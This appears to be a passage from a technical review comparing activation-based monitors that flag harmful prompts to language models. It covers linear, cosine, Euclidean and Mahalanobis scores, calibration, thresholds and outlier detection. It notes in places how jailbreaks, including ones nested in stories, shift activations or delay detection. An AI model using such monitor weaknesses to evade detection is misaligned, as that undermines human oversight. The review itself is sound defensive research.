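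The 73° average gap between the angular and linear directions can't replace that test. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the ordinary angle between two monitors' directions can mislead, and that the comparison should account for how activations vary. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along another. If one monitor projects onto the first axis and the other's direction is 73° away, their scores would still have a correlation of 0.77, because both depend mostly on the first axis.

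### Several harm directions in one model

A linear monitor's "harm direction" depends on how developers extract the activations. In the four chat models, the max-pooled and last-token directions were 73° apart on average, but each also worked on the other kind of activation. The max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 on last-token activations, and the last-token direction averaged 0.940 on max-pooled ones.

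Llorente-Saguer then removed directions from the activations to see what remained. Removing a direction $w$ of length 1 means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot w)\,w.$$

Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means from max-pooled activations, then trained a new optimised projection. Its AUROC averaged 0.598 in the four chat models, down from 0.987, and was close to chance in both Qwen models. Llorente-Saguer concludes that information about harm is concentrated along one direction.

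That conclusion is too strong, because the test almost guarantees a large drop. Removing the difference of means gives harmful and benign prompts the same mean in the training data. Every linear score then has the same average for both, and a new monitor can use only differences in the shapes of the two distributions. Shah and colleagues instead removed directions their probes had learned, which may leave part of the difference between the means. Their new probes were still about 87% accurate.

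Removing one extraction method's direction from the other's activations is a more informative test. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from max-pooled activations, the AUROC of a new monitor changed by at most 0.010 on raw prompts and 0.020 on templated ones. So a max-pooled monitor works about as well without the direction that a last-token monitor finds.

One explanation is that the two directions measure different things. The model prepares its reply at the last token of the chat template, so the direction there may partly reflect refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this distinction by steering models. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's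 judgement of the instruction. They also found that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats the harmfulness and refusal directions as separable, and reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts its answer.

Results from the abliterated models fit this explanation. Removing refusal from the weights changed the AUROC of the optimised projection on max-pooled activations by at most 0.007, so that monitor does not seem to depend on refusal. But max-pooling combines entries from different tokens, so it could also change the direction for reasons unrelated to refusal. Fitting a last-token monitor to an abliterated model with a chat template would help tell the two explanations apart.

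Further training can also change the direction. In Gemma-3, the difference of means turned by 73° between the base and chat versions (unrelated to the other two 73° figures in this study). When Llorente-Saguer used the base model's direction on the chat model, the AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, and the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 75% to 18%. A direction fitted to the chat model worked well, so the information was still present along a different direction.

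In the other three families, the direction turned by only 17° to 39°, and the AUROC fell by at most 0.010. The cause of Gemma's larger rotation is unknown. A developer who reuses a monitor after further training could miss such a failure if they checked only the AUROC.

### Monitors that use covariance

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared cosine, Euclidean and Mahalanobis scores on the same harmful prompts. Chen and colleagues came close, but they fitted their monitors only to safe examples. Across their five larger models, Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.692 for a method that uses Euclidean distance to cluster centres. But the Euclidean method also learns its own representation, which may explain its lower score. Chen and colleagues didn't test a cosine monitor, and they used the last token of the model's response instead of the prompt.

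*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares Euclidean and cosine scores for detecting hidden behaviours in a suspect model. The method trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations differ. Cosine scores separated hidden behaviours more sharply than Euclidean scores did. This supports ignoring length when comparing two models, which is a different task from separating harmful and benign prompts in one model.

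A positional monitor can also use labelled examples of both classes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, built one that follows activations while the model writes its answer. They chose eight layers and reduced the activations at each to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis. They then fitted one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. The score for each new token is

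$$d_{\text{benign}}(x) - d_{\text{malicious}}(x),$$

where each $d$ is a Mahalanobis distance that uses that class's own mean and covariance. A high score means that the activation is far from the benign region compared with the malicious one. Because the covariances differ, the boundary between the classes can curve.

TrajGuard averages the scores over recent tokens and over the eight layers. If the average stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model, by default the one writing the answer, whether the answer so far is unsafe. The table shows the average success rate across 12 kinds of jailbreak.

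| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 5% |

In this test, Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, was given only the prompt. This matters because the activations for jailbreak prompts were often close to benign ones at the end of the prompt, and moved towards the malicious region only as the model answered. TrajGuard usually detected an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for attacks that hide the request inside nested stories.

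The low false-alarm rate also depends on the language model's check. In Vicuna, the full system raised the false-positive rate by 1.5 percentage points on XSTest and did not raise it on Alpaca. Without the check, the rate on the benign prompts rose by 18.4 points. TrajGuard is therefore good evidence for monitoring the answer as the model writes it, but weaker evidence for using position to detect harm. Liu and colleagues did not test an angular score on the same activations.

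### Following the angle through the layers

*HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) presents an angular monitor that takes measurements across layers. It builds on the finding in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that the activations of harmful prompts turn steadily towards a learned harm direction as they pass through the layers. The monitor fits this direction at each layer by linear discriminant analysis, then calculates the cosine between the direction and the last token's activation.

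A small neural network with 288 parameters classifies the resulting sequence of cosines from seven features:

- the final cosine and the average over all layers
- the total rise, the curvature and how consistently the cosine rises
- the first layer where the cosine passes a threshold, and its value there

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on one collection, WildGuardMix, and tested it on eight. Its average F1 score, out of 100, was 86.3 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 89.3 in OLMo2-7B and 84.7 in Qwen3-8B. The best of four separate safety classifiers scored 87.8. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, the highest score among those classifiers was 96.9, and HERALD beat it only in OLMo2, where it scored 98.4.

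Depth contributed little. In the first three models, the final cosine alone scored 84.7, 84.4 and 87.8, so the other six features added less than two points. Replacing every learned direction with a random one still gave scores of about 77 to 80. Much of the score therefore doesn't depend on finding the right direction for harm, perhaps because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in many other ways.

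Mohammad and Bayazıt also measured the effect of normalisation, which makes this the closest existing test of a linear monitor with and without the norm:

| What HERALD normalises | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.5 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| The harm direction | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| The harm direction and the activation | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Normalising the activations raised HERALD's F1 by 1.2 to 1.5 points. But HERALD compares values across layers, and norms usually grow with depth, so without normalisation a projection could rise just because the activation became longer. The gain may come from removing that growth, which wouldn't help a monitor at a single layer.

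The covariance estimate mattered much more. Mohammad and Bayazıt used shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix. Without shrinkage, F1 in OLMo2 fell from 89.3 to 63.7. The plain difference of means, which needs no covariance estimate, gave 88.5.

### Comparison with dedicated classifiers

Llorente-Saguer ran four published safety classifiers on the same test set as the 12 models. Three are language models that read the prompt as text, and the fourth, Latent Guard, is an activation monitor from Zhao and colleagues. The results for the optimised projection and angle are averages over the 12 models.

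| Monitor | Parameters | AUROC | Caught at 1% FPR | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 0.998 | 99.6% | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 0.994 | 93.2% | 74 ms |
| Optimised projection | one direction | 0.982 | 79.7% | 4 ms |
| Optimised angle | one direction | 0.962 | 60.7% | not reported |
| Latent Guard | uses the host model | 0.959 | 57.6% | 16 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 0.939 | 30.4% | 90 ms |

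The 4-millisecond figure applies only when the host model is processing the prompt anyway. The optimised projection took 26 milliseconds when run separately, which includes the host model's computation, as does Latent Guard's 16 milliseconds. The classifiers ran on a faster graphics card, so the optimised projection's speed advantage over them is larger than the table shows.

WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 clearly beat both the angular and linear monitors. ShieldGemma did poorly mostly because of the benign prompts from XSTest. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught only 15% to 31% of harmful prompts when the benign prompts came from XSTest, compared with 80% to 95% when they came from Alpaca. A different mix of benign prompts could therefore change the ranking of the monitors.

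Activation monitors can also compete with classifiers of this size. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues combined small neural networks at several layers into a detector with fewer than 5 million parameters. It outperformed Llama Guard 3 across seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Better extraction narrows the gap even for a single direction. With last-token activations and a chat template, the optimised projection caught 91% in the four chat models, which is close to Llama Guard 3's result. Llorente-Saguer reports no angular monitor for those activations. A developer would probably use that extraction method for a chat model, so the main comparison between angle and projection leaves out the setting that matters most in practice.

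## Can the scores be read as probabilities, and where should the threshold lie?

AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR depend only on how a monitor ranks prompts. An operator may want to know how likely a prompt is to be harmful, for example to decide whether to block it or send it to a reviewer. A monitor is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the prompts it scores at 80% are harmful. The probabilities from a fitted vMF are usually far too close to 0 or 1, but this is easy to correct. Operators can also set a threshold without calibrated scores, but the false-alarm rate may change whenever the traffic does.

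A monitor can rank prompts well but be badly calibrated, or be well calibrated but rank them poorly. If it gives every harmful prompt a 99% probability of being harmful and every benign one 98%, its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities for benign prompts are far too high. On a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every request 0.1% is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5.

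### Why a fitted vMF is overconfident

Take one vMF for benign prompts and one for harmful prompts, both with the earlier concentration of 960. If the two classes are equally common, the formula that Anudeep and Sundaresan give for class probabilities becomes

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\cos\theta_h-\cos\theta_b)}}.$$

If a prompt's cosine with the harmful mean is 0.05 higher than its cosine with the benign mean, the log-likelihood ratio is 960 × 0.05 = 48, which means odds of about 7 × 10²⁰ to one that the prompt is harmful. No monitor in these experiments is nearly that reliable. If a monitor has an AUROC of 0.98 and its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, the odds for a typical harmful prompt should be only about 70 to one.

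The error comes from assuming equal spread along every axis perpendicular to the mean direction. In the 1,024-dimensional example, the vMF implies a standard deviation of 0.025 along each of these axes. If prompts in both classes have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the axis that separates them, the variance there is 16 times what the model assumes, and the log-likelihood ratio is about 16 times too large. The correct value would be 3, or odds of 20 to one. Estimating $\kappa$ more precisely wouldn't help, because it is a single number that describes the average spread over all the axes.

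Gaussian models that treat the entries of an activation as independent are overconfident in the same way. If each of 100 entries has a log-likelihood ratio of 0.5, the model adds them up to get 50. But if all 100 entries repeat the same measurement, the correct total is 0.5, or odds of 1.6 to one. So a positional monitor can be just as overconfident, and dropping the norm isn't the cause.

### Rescaling the scores

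In the formula above, $\kappa$ multiplies the difference between the cosines. *von Mises–Fisher Loss* (Scott, Gallagher and Mozer, 2021) calls such a multiplier an inverse temperature. Raising it pushes probabilities away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%. With $\kappa = 60$ instead of 960, the prompt in the example gets a probability of 95%. With $\kappa = 1$, which amounts to using the raw cosines, it gets 51%, and no prompt can get more than 88%.

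There are three common ways to recalibrate a monitor. All of them need labelled prompts that the developer didn't use to fit it.

- Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a constant. In the example, a constant of 16 turns 48 into 3. For two vMFs with equal concentrations, this is the same as lowering $\kappa$.
- Platt scaling fits a slope $a$ and an offset $c$, so that a score $s$ becomes $1/(1+e^{-(as+c)})$. It also works for scores that aren't log odds, such as a distance to a centroid.
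- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If five prompts, from lowest score to highest, are benign, harmful, benign, harmful and harmful, it gives them 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. As those extreme values suggest, it needs many more prompts than the other two methods.

Temperature and Platt scaling leave the ranking of prompts unchanged as long as the slope is positive, and isotonic regression can only add ties. A developer can use these methods to calibrate a cosine or Euclidean monitor, but they won't make it better at separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

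No published study seems to compare the calibration of cosine and Euclidean monitors on harmful requests.

### Does the norm carry confidence?

Dropping the norm could still hurt calibration if longer activations warrant more confidence. The best evidence that they might comes from image classifiers. Scott and colleagues trained networks with a cosine rule, which ignores the length of an image's vector. The length still separated the networks' correct answers from their mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on four image datasets. Scott and colleagues suggest that training pulls an ambiguous image's vector in several directions, and that these pulls partly cancel and leave the vector short. *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern in photographs of cars, where many of the shortest vectors came from images with part of the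 car cropped out or hidden.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) give another reason in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. Training on cosine similarity moves each vector at right angles to itself, which always makes it longer. For example, a step of 1 takes a vector from length 10 to √101, or about 10.05. The kinds of image a network sees most often therefore tend to end up with the longest vectors, and the network should also be most confident about those images.

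Scott and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives this error in percentage points for two of the collections, before and after temperature scaling. The standard rule uses dot products, which depend on vector length, and the vMF rule treats the length of an image's vector as its concentration.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
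|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.8 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 2.2 |
| Cosine | 8.9 | 6.4 | 21.8 | 10.8 |
| vMF | 5.9 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

After temperature scaling, both rules that use length were better calibrated than cosine, but length may not be the reason. Scott and colleagues suspect that scaling works poorly for the cosine networks because they had already learned a temperature.

None of this is likely to apply to harmful requests. These image networks learned to classify or match images, so their vector lengths could come to reflect confidence in that task. A language model learns mainly to predict text, so there's no obvious reason for the length of its activations to reflect confidence about harm. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) found in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* that the squared length of a word vector measures how much information the word carries about the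 words likely to appear near it. An activation might likewise be long because the prompt ends in a very specific word, whether or not the request is harmful.

A linear monitor on raw activations gives more confident probabilities for longer activation vectors, because for a given direction its log odds (apart from any offset) are proportional to the norm. If a prompt has log odds of 3, or a probability of 95%, changing the norm by 8% moves the probability only between 94% and 96%. That is the typical variation in most of the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured. With Gemma's variation of 53%, the probability moves between 80% and 99%. One could test whether that movement is useful by fitting Platt scaling to a cosine score on harmful and benign requests, with and without the norm as a second input.

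### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, about the average for the best linear monitor in Llorente-Saguer's tests. Out of a million requests, the monitor flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so only about 7% of its 10,790 alarms are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% with the monitor still catching 80% of harmful requests.

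A calibrated probability also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a developer calibrates the monitor on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, and a new prompt gets a 95% probability of being harmful, or log odds of 3. If one request in 1,000 on the service is harmful, the operator has to subtract log 999, or 6.9, which leaves log odds of −3.9, or a probability of 2%. The correction is simple if the operator knows what share of requests is harmful, but that share is hard to measure and can change quickly.

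Published tests of probes often use balanced datasets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Half of the test examples were high-stakes. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text.

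McKenzie and colleagues describe their probe's calibration as imperfect, so when they passed uncertain cases to a larger model, they chose the scores nearest the median instead of those nearest 50%. That makes sense when half of the examples are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between the classes. On a service where almost every request is benign, the median is the score of an ordinary benign request, so the same rule would send the larger model ordinary benign requests instead of uncertain ones.

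The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and it can be far from 50%. For the probes in Gemini, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error on validation prompts, with a weight of 50 on the false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts and 5 on the share of attacks missed. If higher scores always mean stronger evidence of an attack, this amounts to flagging a request when its score is at least ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary prompts. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a request at that threshold has about a 1% probability of being one.

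An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth raising if the next step takes few resources. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that probes can't be used alone where false alarms directly affect users, but can work as a first filter. In the example above, the monitor would send about 1.1% of requests to a larger model.

### Setting the threshold on benign prompts

Developers can limit false alarms by setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores for benign prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts and a limit of 1%, they would flag anything that scores at least as high as the tenth-highest prompt. Alfano and colleagues used benign conversations to set thresholds on probe scores, without converting the scores into probabilities.

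Tied scores can make it impossible to hit the limit exactly. Alfano and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, a language model, as a text monitor that rates harm in whole numbers from 0 to 100. A 1% limit allowed 38 alarms on 3,846 benign conversations, but the threshold they chose gave only 23, presumably because the next lower threshold would have given more than 38.

Conformal prediction turns the quantile method into a guarantee. Suppose we have the scores of $n$ benign prompts and get a new benign prompt from the same source. If nothing distinguishes the new prompt from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. Its chance of ranking among the highest $k$ is therefore

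$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

If we score 999 benign prompts and flag a new one only when its score would be among the ten highest of all 1,000, the false-alarm rate is 1%, or less if we count ties as safe. This guarantee holds for any score, including that of a vMF with a badly wrong $\kappa$. The choice between direction and position then affects only how many harmful prompts the monitor catches, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

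The guarantee also holds only on average over the benign samples the developer might have drawn. With 99 benign prompts, a 1% limit means flagging anything that scores above all of them, and the true false-alarm rate has about a one-in-seven chance of exceeding 2%. With 999 prompts, the true rate will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%.

Operators can get larger samples of benign requests from their own recent traffic without labelling it, because nearly all of it is benign. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and 80% of harmful requests score above the threshold, those high-scoring harmful requests make up 0.08% of all traffic. That hardly matters if the false-positive limit is 1%, but it uses up most of a 0.1% limit, so the threshold ends up too high.

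### When the traffic changes

Quantile thresholds and conformal guarantees assume that new benign requests resemble the ones the developer used to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on benign coding requests averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 1.1% of the short benign prompts and 82% of the long ones.

That probe adds up the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of raising an alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 1% for a 10,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It flagged 0.7% of the short benign prompts and 1.2% of the long ones.

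The false-positive rate depends on the subject of a request as well as its length. At the same threshold, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless requests about cybersecurity and 11.5% of harmless conversations about it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a detector that flagged almost none of XSTest's harmless prompts but 21% of those in OR-Bench-hard, a harder collection of benign prompts. Operators can set separate thresholds for the kinds of prompts they can foresee, such as longer ones, but they need benign examples of each.

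### Same topic, different intent

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) asks whether activation monitors detect harmful intent or only dangerous topics. For example, "How do I kill this?" could be about a computer process or a person. The paper's first version, from July 2026, tested a cosine monitor on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The monitor compares the activations at the start of a model's answer with typical examples from 24 dangerous and 19 harmless categories. It blocks the answer if, on average over the first few tokens, the highest cosine with a dangerous example is greater than the highest cosine with a harmless one.

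Schwarz tested the monitor on 480 harmful prompts, which a keyword filter had selected from three public collections. The monitor blocked 95.5% to 97.7% of the attacks that the models complied with, but it also blocked 59.6% to 68.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The threshold may be part of the problem, since Schwarz didn't use any data to adjust it. With a higher threshold, the monitor would have blocked fewer harmless prompts but might have missed more attacks.

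Schwarz built 163 pairs of requests to test whether any threshold would work. Each pair has a disguised harmful request and a harmless twin on the same topic with similar wording. Schwarz also checked how the models answered 70 of the pairs. Llama gave harmful help in 61% of its answers to the harmful requests and 1% of its answers to the twins.

Schwarz then fitted a difference-of-means monitor to ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts and applied it to the pairs. Its AUROC was at least 0.996 on new prompts from those collections, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on the pairs. A threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests would have blocked between 78.5% and 92% of their harmless counterparts.

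Even so, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 66% to 85% of pairs. This can happen when the topic affects the score more than the intent does. Suppose a harmful request about weapons scores 9 and its twin scores 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and its twin scores 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to catch the fraud request also blocks the harmless question about weapons.

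A revised version extends the test to 450 pairs and five models with up to 32 billion parameters. Schwarz set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts from the original collections. On the main set of 70 pairs, the difference-of-means monitors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 69% to 99% of the twins. But they blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, so a developer who checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have thought the threshold was safe.

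Monitors that accounted for covariance did much better. Schwarz fitted one kind, a whitened difference of means, to about 3,000 requests from 43 categories, and set its threshold on another 1,074. The table shows the results for three models when Schwarz applied the same thresholds to the pairs.

| Requests | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Used to set the threshold | 95% | 0.2% |
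| Main set, 70 pairs | 94–97% | 16–26% |
| 120 pairs | 83–88% | 6–13% |
| 217 pairs | 81–85% | 5–7% |
| 43 pairs | 81–91% | 9–14% |

On the main set, this monitor ranked every harmful request above its twin, but it still blocked up to a quarter of the twins. Covariance may not account for all of the improvement, because Schwarz also changed the training prompts, the pooling and the chat template.

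Vocabulary may explain much of the high scores on the original collections. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated those collections with an AUROC of 0.976, but its AUROC on the pairs was only about 0.54. The activations contain information about intent, since logistic regression trained directly on the 70 pairs had an AUROC of at least 0.986 on pairs it hadn't seen. But in the first version, classifiers trained on pairs blocked at least 80% of XSTest at a threshold that caught 95% of the pairs' harmful requests.

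If a monitor responds mostly to topic, its false alarms can be concentrated on a few topics even when its overall false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1% of benign requests are about drugs, weapons or hacking, and the monitor blocks 70% of these and no other benign requests. Its false-alarm rate is 0.7%, within a 1% limit, but a nurse asking about overdoses or an engineer checking for security flaws would usually be blocked. Separate thresholds for sensitive topics could reduce this imbalance if the operator has benign examples of each topic and can identify each request's topic.

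## How does each monitor treat outliers and unfamiliar requests?

An outlier is an activation unlike the ones in a monitor's training data. It may come from a harmful request, but it often comes from a harmless one, such as a request in a new language or format. Different scoring rules detect different kinds of outlier, and some rules give certain outliers the safest possible score. Researchers have compared the rules most thoroughly on images, where the best detectors usually ignore the norm but account for how much activations vary along each axis. These results may not hold for language models.

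### Three kinds of outlier

An activation can have an unusual norm, an unusual direction, or both. A few extreme entries usually affect both. Suppose benign activations have the centroid (10, 0, 0) and standard deviations of 2, 1 and 1 along the three axes, and the harmful centroid is (10, 4, 0). The table compares a typical harmful activation with four outliers that match the benign centroid on the second axis, the only axis on which the two centroids differ. The linear score is −1 at the benign centroid and +1 at the harmful one. The other three scores are measured from the benign centroid.

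| New activation | Angle | Euclidean distance | Linear score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmful, (10, 4, 0) | 22° | 4 | +1 | 4 |
| Twice as long, (20, 0, 0) | 0° | 10 | −1 | 5 |
| Half as long, (5, 0, 0) | 0° | 5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Turned, (8, 0, 6) | 37° | 6.3 | −1 | 6.1 |
| One extreme entry, (10, 0, 100) | 84° | 100 | −1 | 100 |

Suppose each threshold is just low enough to flag the typical harmful activation. The Euclidean monitor then flags all four outliers, and the linear monitor flags none. The cosine monitor flags the turned activation and the one with the extreme entry. The Mahalanobis monitor flags all but the half-length activation, which scores below the threshold because benign activations vary more along the first axis.

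If all four outliers are harmless, the linear monitor has avoided four false alarms. But if one is a kind of harmful request missing from the training data, the monitor gives it the same score as an average benign prompt.

The linear monitor is unaffected by the extreme entry only because its direction is exactly right. If the developer had estimated the difference of means as (0, 4, 0.1) instead of (0, 4, 0), the last activation would score about +0.25, closer to the harmful centroid than to the benign one.

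### Short activations and extreme entries

Cosine scores are more sensitive to noise when an activation is short. In high dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the activation, so noise of length $e$ turns an activation of norm $r$ by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{e}{r} \approx \frac{e}{r}\ \text{radians}.$$

Noise of length 1 turns an activation of norm 10 by 6° and one of norm 2 by 27°, though both move a Euclidean distance of 1. This difference in angle matters little in most Llama and Qwen models, whose activation norms are fairly steady. In Gemma, an activation one standard deviation shorter than average would turn about twice as far as an average one. The effect is weaker if longer activations also contain more noise.

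An extreme entry causes different problems depending on whether every prompt has it. Suppose an activation has 1,024 entries. One is about 1,000 for every prompt, with a standard deviation of 50, and the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The extreme entry accounts for 71% of the average squared distance between unrelated prompts, so a Euclidean monitor mostly measures that entry. Any two unrelated prompts have a cosine of about 0.999, but the small differences between cosines still come from the other 1,023 entries, which could be why the angular monitor held up in the middle layers of Qwen2.5. Mahalanobis distance divides the extreme entry by its own standard deviation, so it counts no more than any other.

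Now suppose only one prompt has an extreme entry, 100 higher than usual. This raises the norm of its activation from 32 to 105, lowers its cosine with the benign centroid from 0.6 to 0.18, and puts it at a Euclidean distance of more than 100 from the centroid. Both monitors would probably raise an alarm. A Mahalanobis monitor would react just as strongly, because the entry is 100 standard deviations from its usual value. Capping each entry at the highest value seen in benign prompts would reduce the outlier's effect, but it could also hide a useful warning.

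### Why image detectors drop the norm

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs unlike a model's training data. A common method for image classifiers fits a mean to each class and one covariance shared by all classes, then scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why this works well in some classifiers and badly in others. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar images, 58% passed in a SwinV2 model, compared with 31% in a ViT model that was slightly less accurate as a classifier.

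They traced the difference to the norms. If activations followed a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, nearly all of them would have a norm close to

$$\sqrt{\text{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the entries. In the SwinV2 model, norms varied far more than this, both within and between classes. Images with long activations tended to look unfamiliar to the detector and images with short ones familiar, whatever they showed.

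Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling the activations of the unfamiliar images in SwinV2. The detector caught every image when they doubled the norms and accepted every image when they halved them. It also accepted the zero vector.

High-dimensional geometry explains why a vector of zeros looks familiar. The average squared Mahalanobis distance between a training image and its class mean equals the number of dimensions, here 1,024. The zero vector therefore looks more familiar than a typical training image if it is less than √1,024 = 32 standard deviations from at least one class mean. The vMF has a similar flaw at its mean direction.

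Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each activation by its norm, both when estimating the means and covariance and when testing a new image. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that passed, averaged over five collections. The last column covers a detector that also normalises activations but measures distance to nearby training images and uses no covariance.

| Image model | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, normalised | Nearest neighbours, normalised |
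|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% | 31.2% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 54.3% |
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% | 48.9% |

Normalising improved the Mahalanobis detector in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with the "augreg" recipe, which produces norms that vary little, so the benefit seems to depend on how much the norms vary. Dropping the norm was not enough by itself, since the nearest-neighbour detector, which drops it, did worse on average than the raw Mahalanobis detector, which keeps it and uses a covariance.

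Normalising also fixed some basic failures. Plain black or single-colour images should be easy to recognise as unfamiliar, but they often produce short activations. With raw activations, the SwinV2 detector let through at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 simple tests of this kind. With normalised activations, it passed all 17. Unfamiliar photographs, however, often had longer activations than familiar ones, so length is not a reliable sign of an outlier.

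*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) normalises activations for a related reason. The covariance is hard to invert when one axis accounts for most of the variance. Normalising helps if that variance comes from differences in length. In the example where every prompt has an entry of about 1,000, normalising brings that entry close to 1 for every prompt, so it hardly varies. Normalising would not help if the directions varied mostly along one axis.

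### Between position and direction

A detector can also keep part of the norm. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rescale each activation $x$ to

$$\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert^{\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the original position, and with $\beta = 1$ only the direction is left. Values between 0 and 1 shrink differences in norm without removing them. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ turns norms of 4 and 16 into 2 and 4. A negative $\beta$ enlarges differences in norm.

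On 12 image models, an average of 37.2% of unfamiliar images passed with raw activations, 36.0% with normalised ones and 35.3% when Janiak and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each model. Full normalisation helped much less than in Müller and Hein's 44 models, and its effect varied widely among the 12. In one CLIP model, it cut the share from 33.5% to 27.8%. In a large ViT, it raised the share from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen $\beta$ brought it back to 25.3%.

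The best $\beta$ also depended on which unfamiliar images the detector had to catch. Janiak and colleagues chose $\beta$ using only familiar images. Their measure combines the number of directions in which the activations vary locally with how quickly the variance falls from one axis to the next. A developer with only benign prompts could try the same approach, but a $\beta$ that suits photographs of unfamiliar objects may not suit harmful requests.

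### Detectors trained for the sphere

Some image detectors use the vMF instead of a Gaussian. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes SIREN, a method for systems that locate objects in photographs. During training, an extra objective pushes each class of object towards its own vMF cluster on a sphere. SIREN scores a new object by its highest density under any of these clusters. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar objects from unfamiliar ones in two settings.

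| Training | Score | Everyday photographs | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 0.503 | 0.768 |
| Ordinary | Nearest neighbours | 0.622 | 0.809 |
| SIREN | vMF | 0.761 | 0.801 |
| SIREN | Nearest neighbours | 0.782 | 0.866 |

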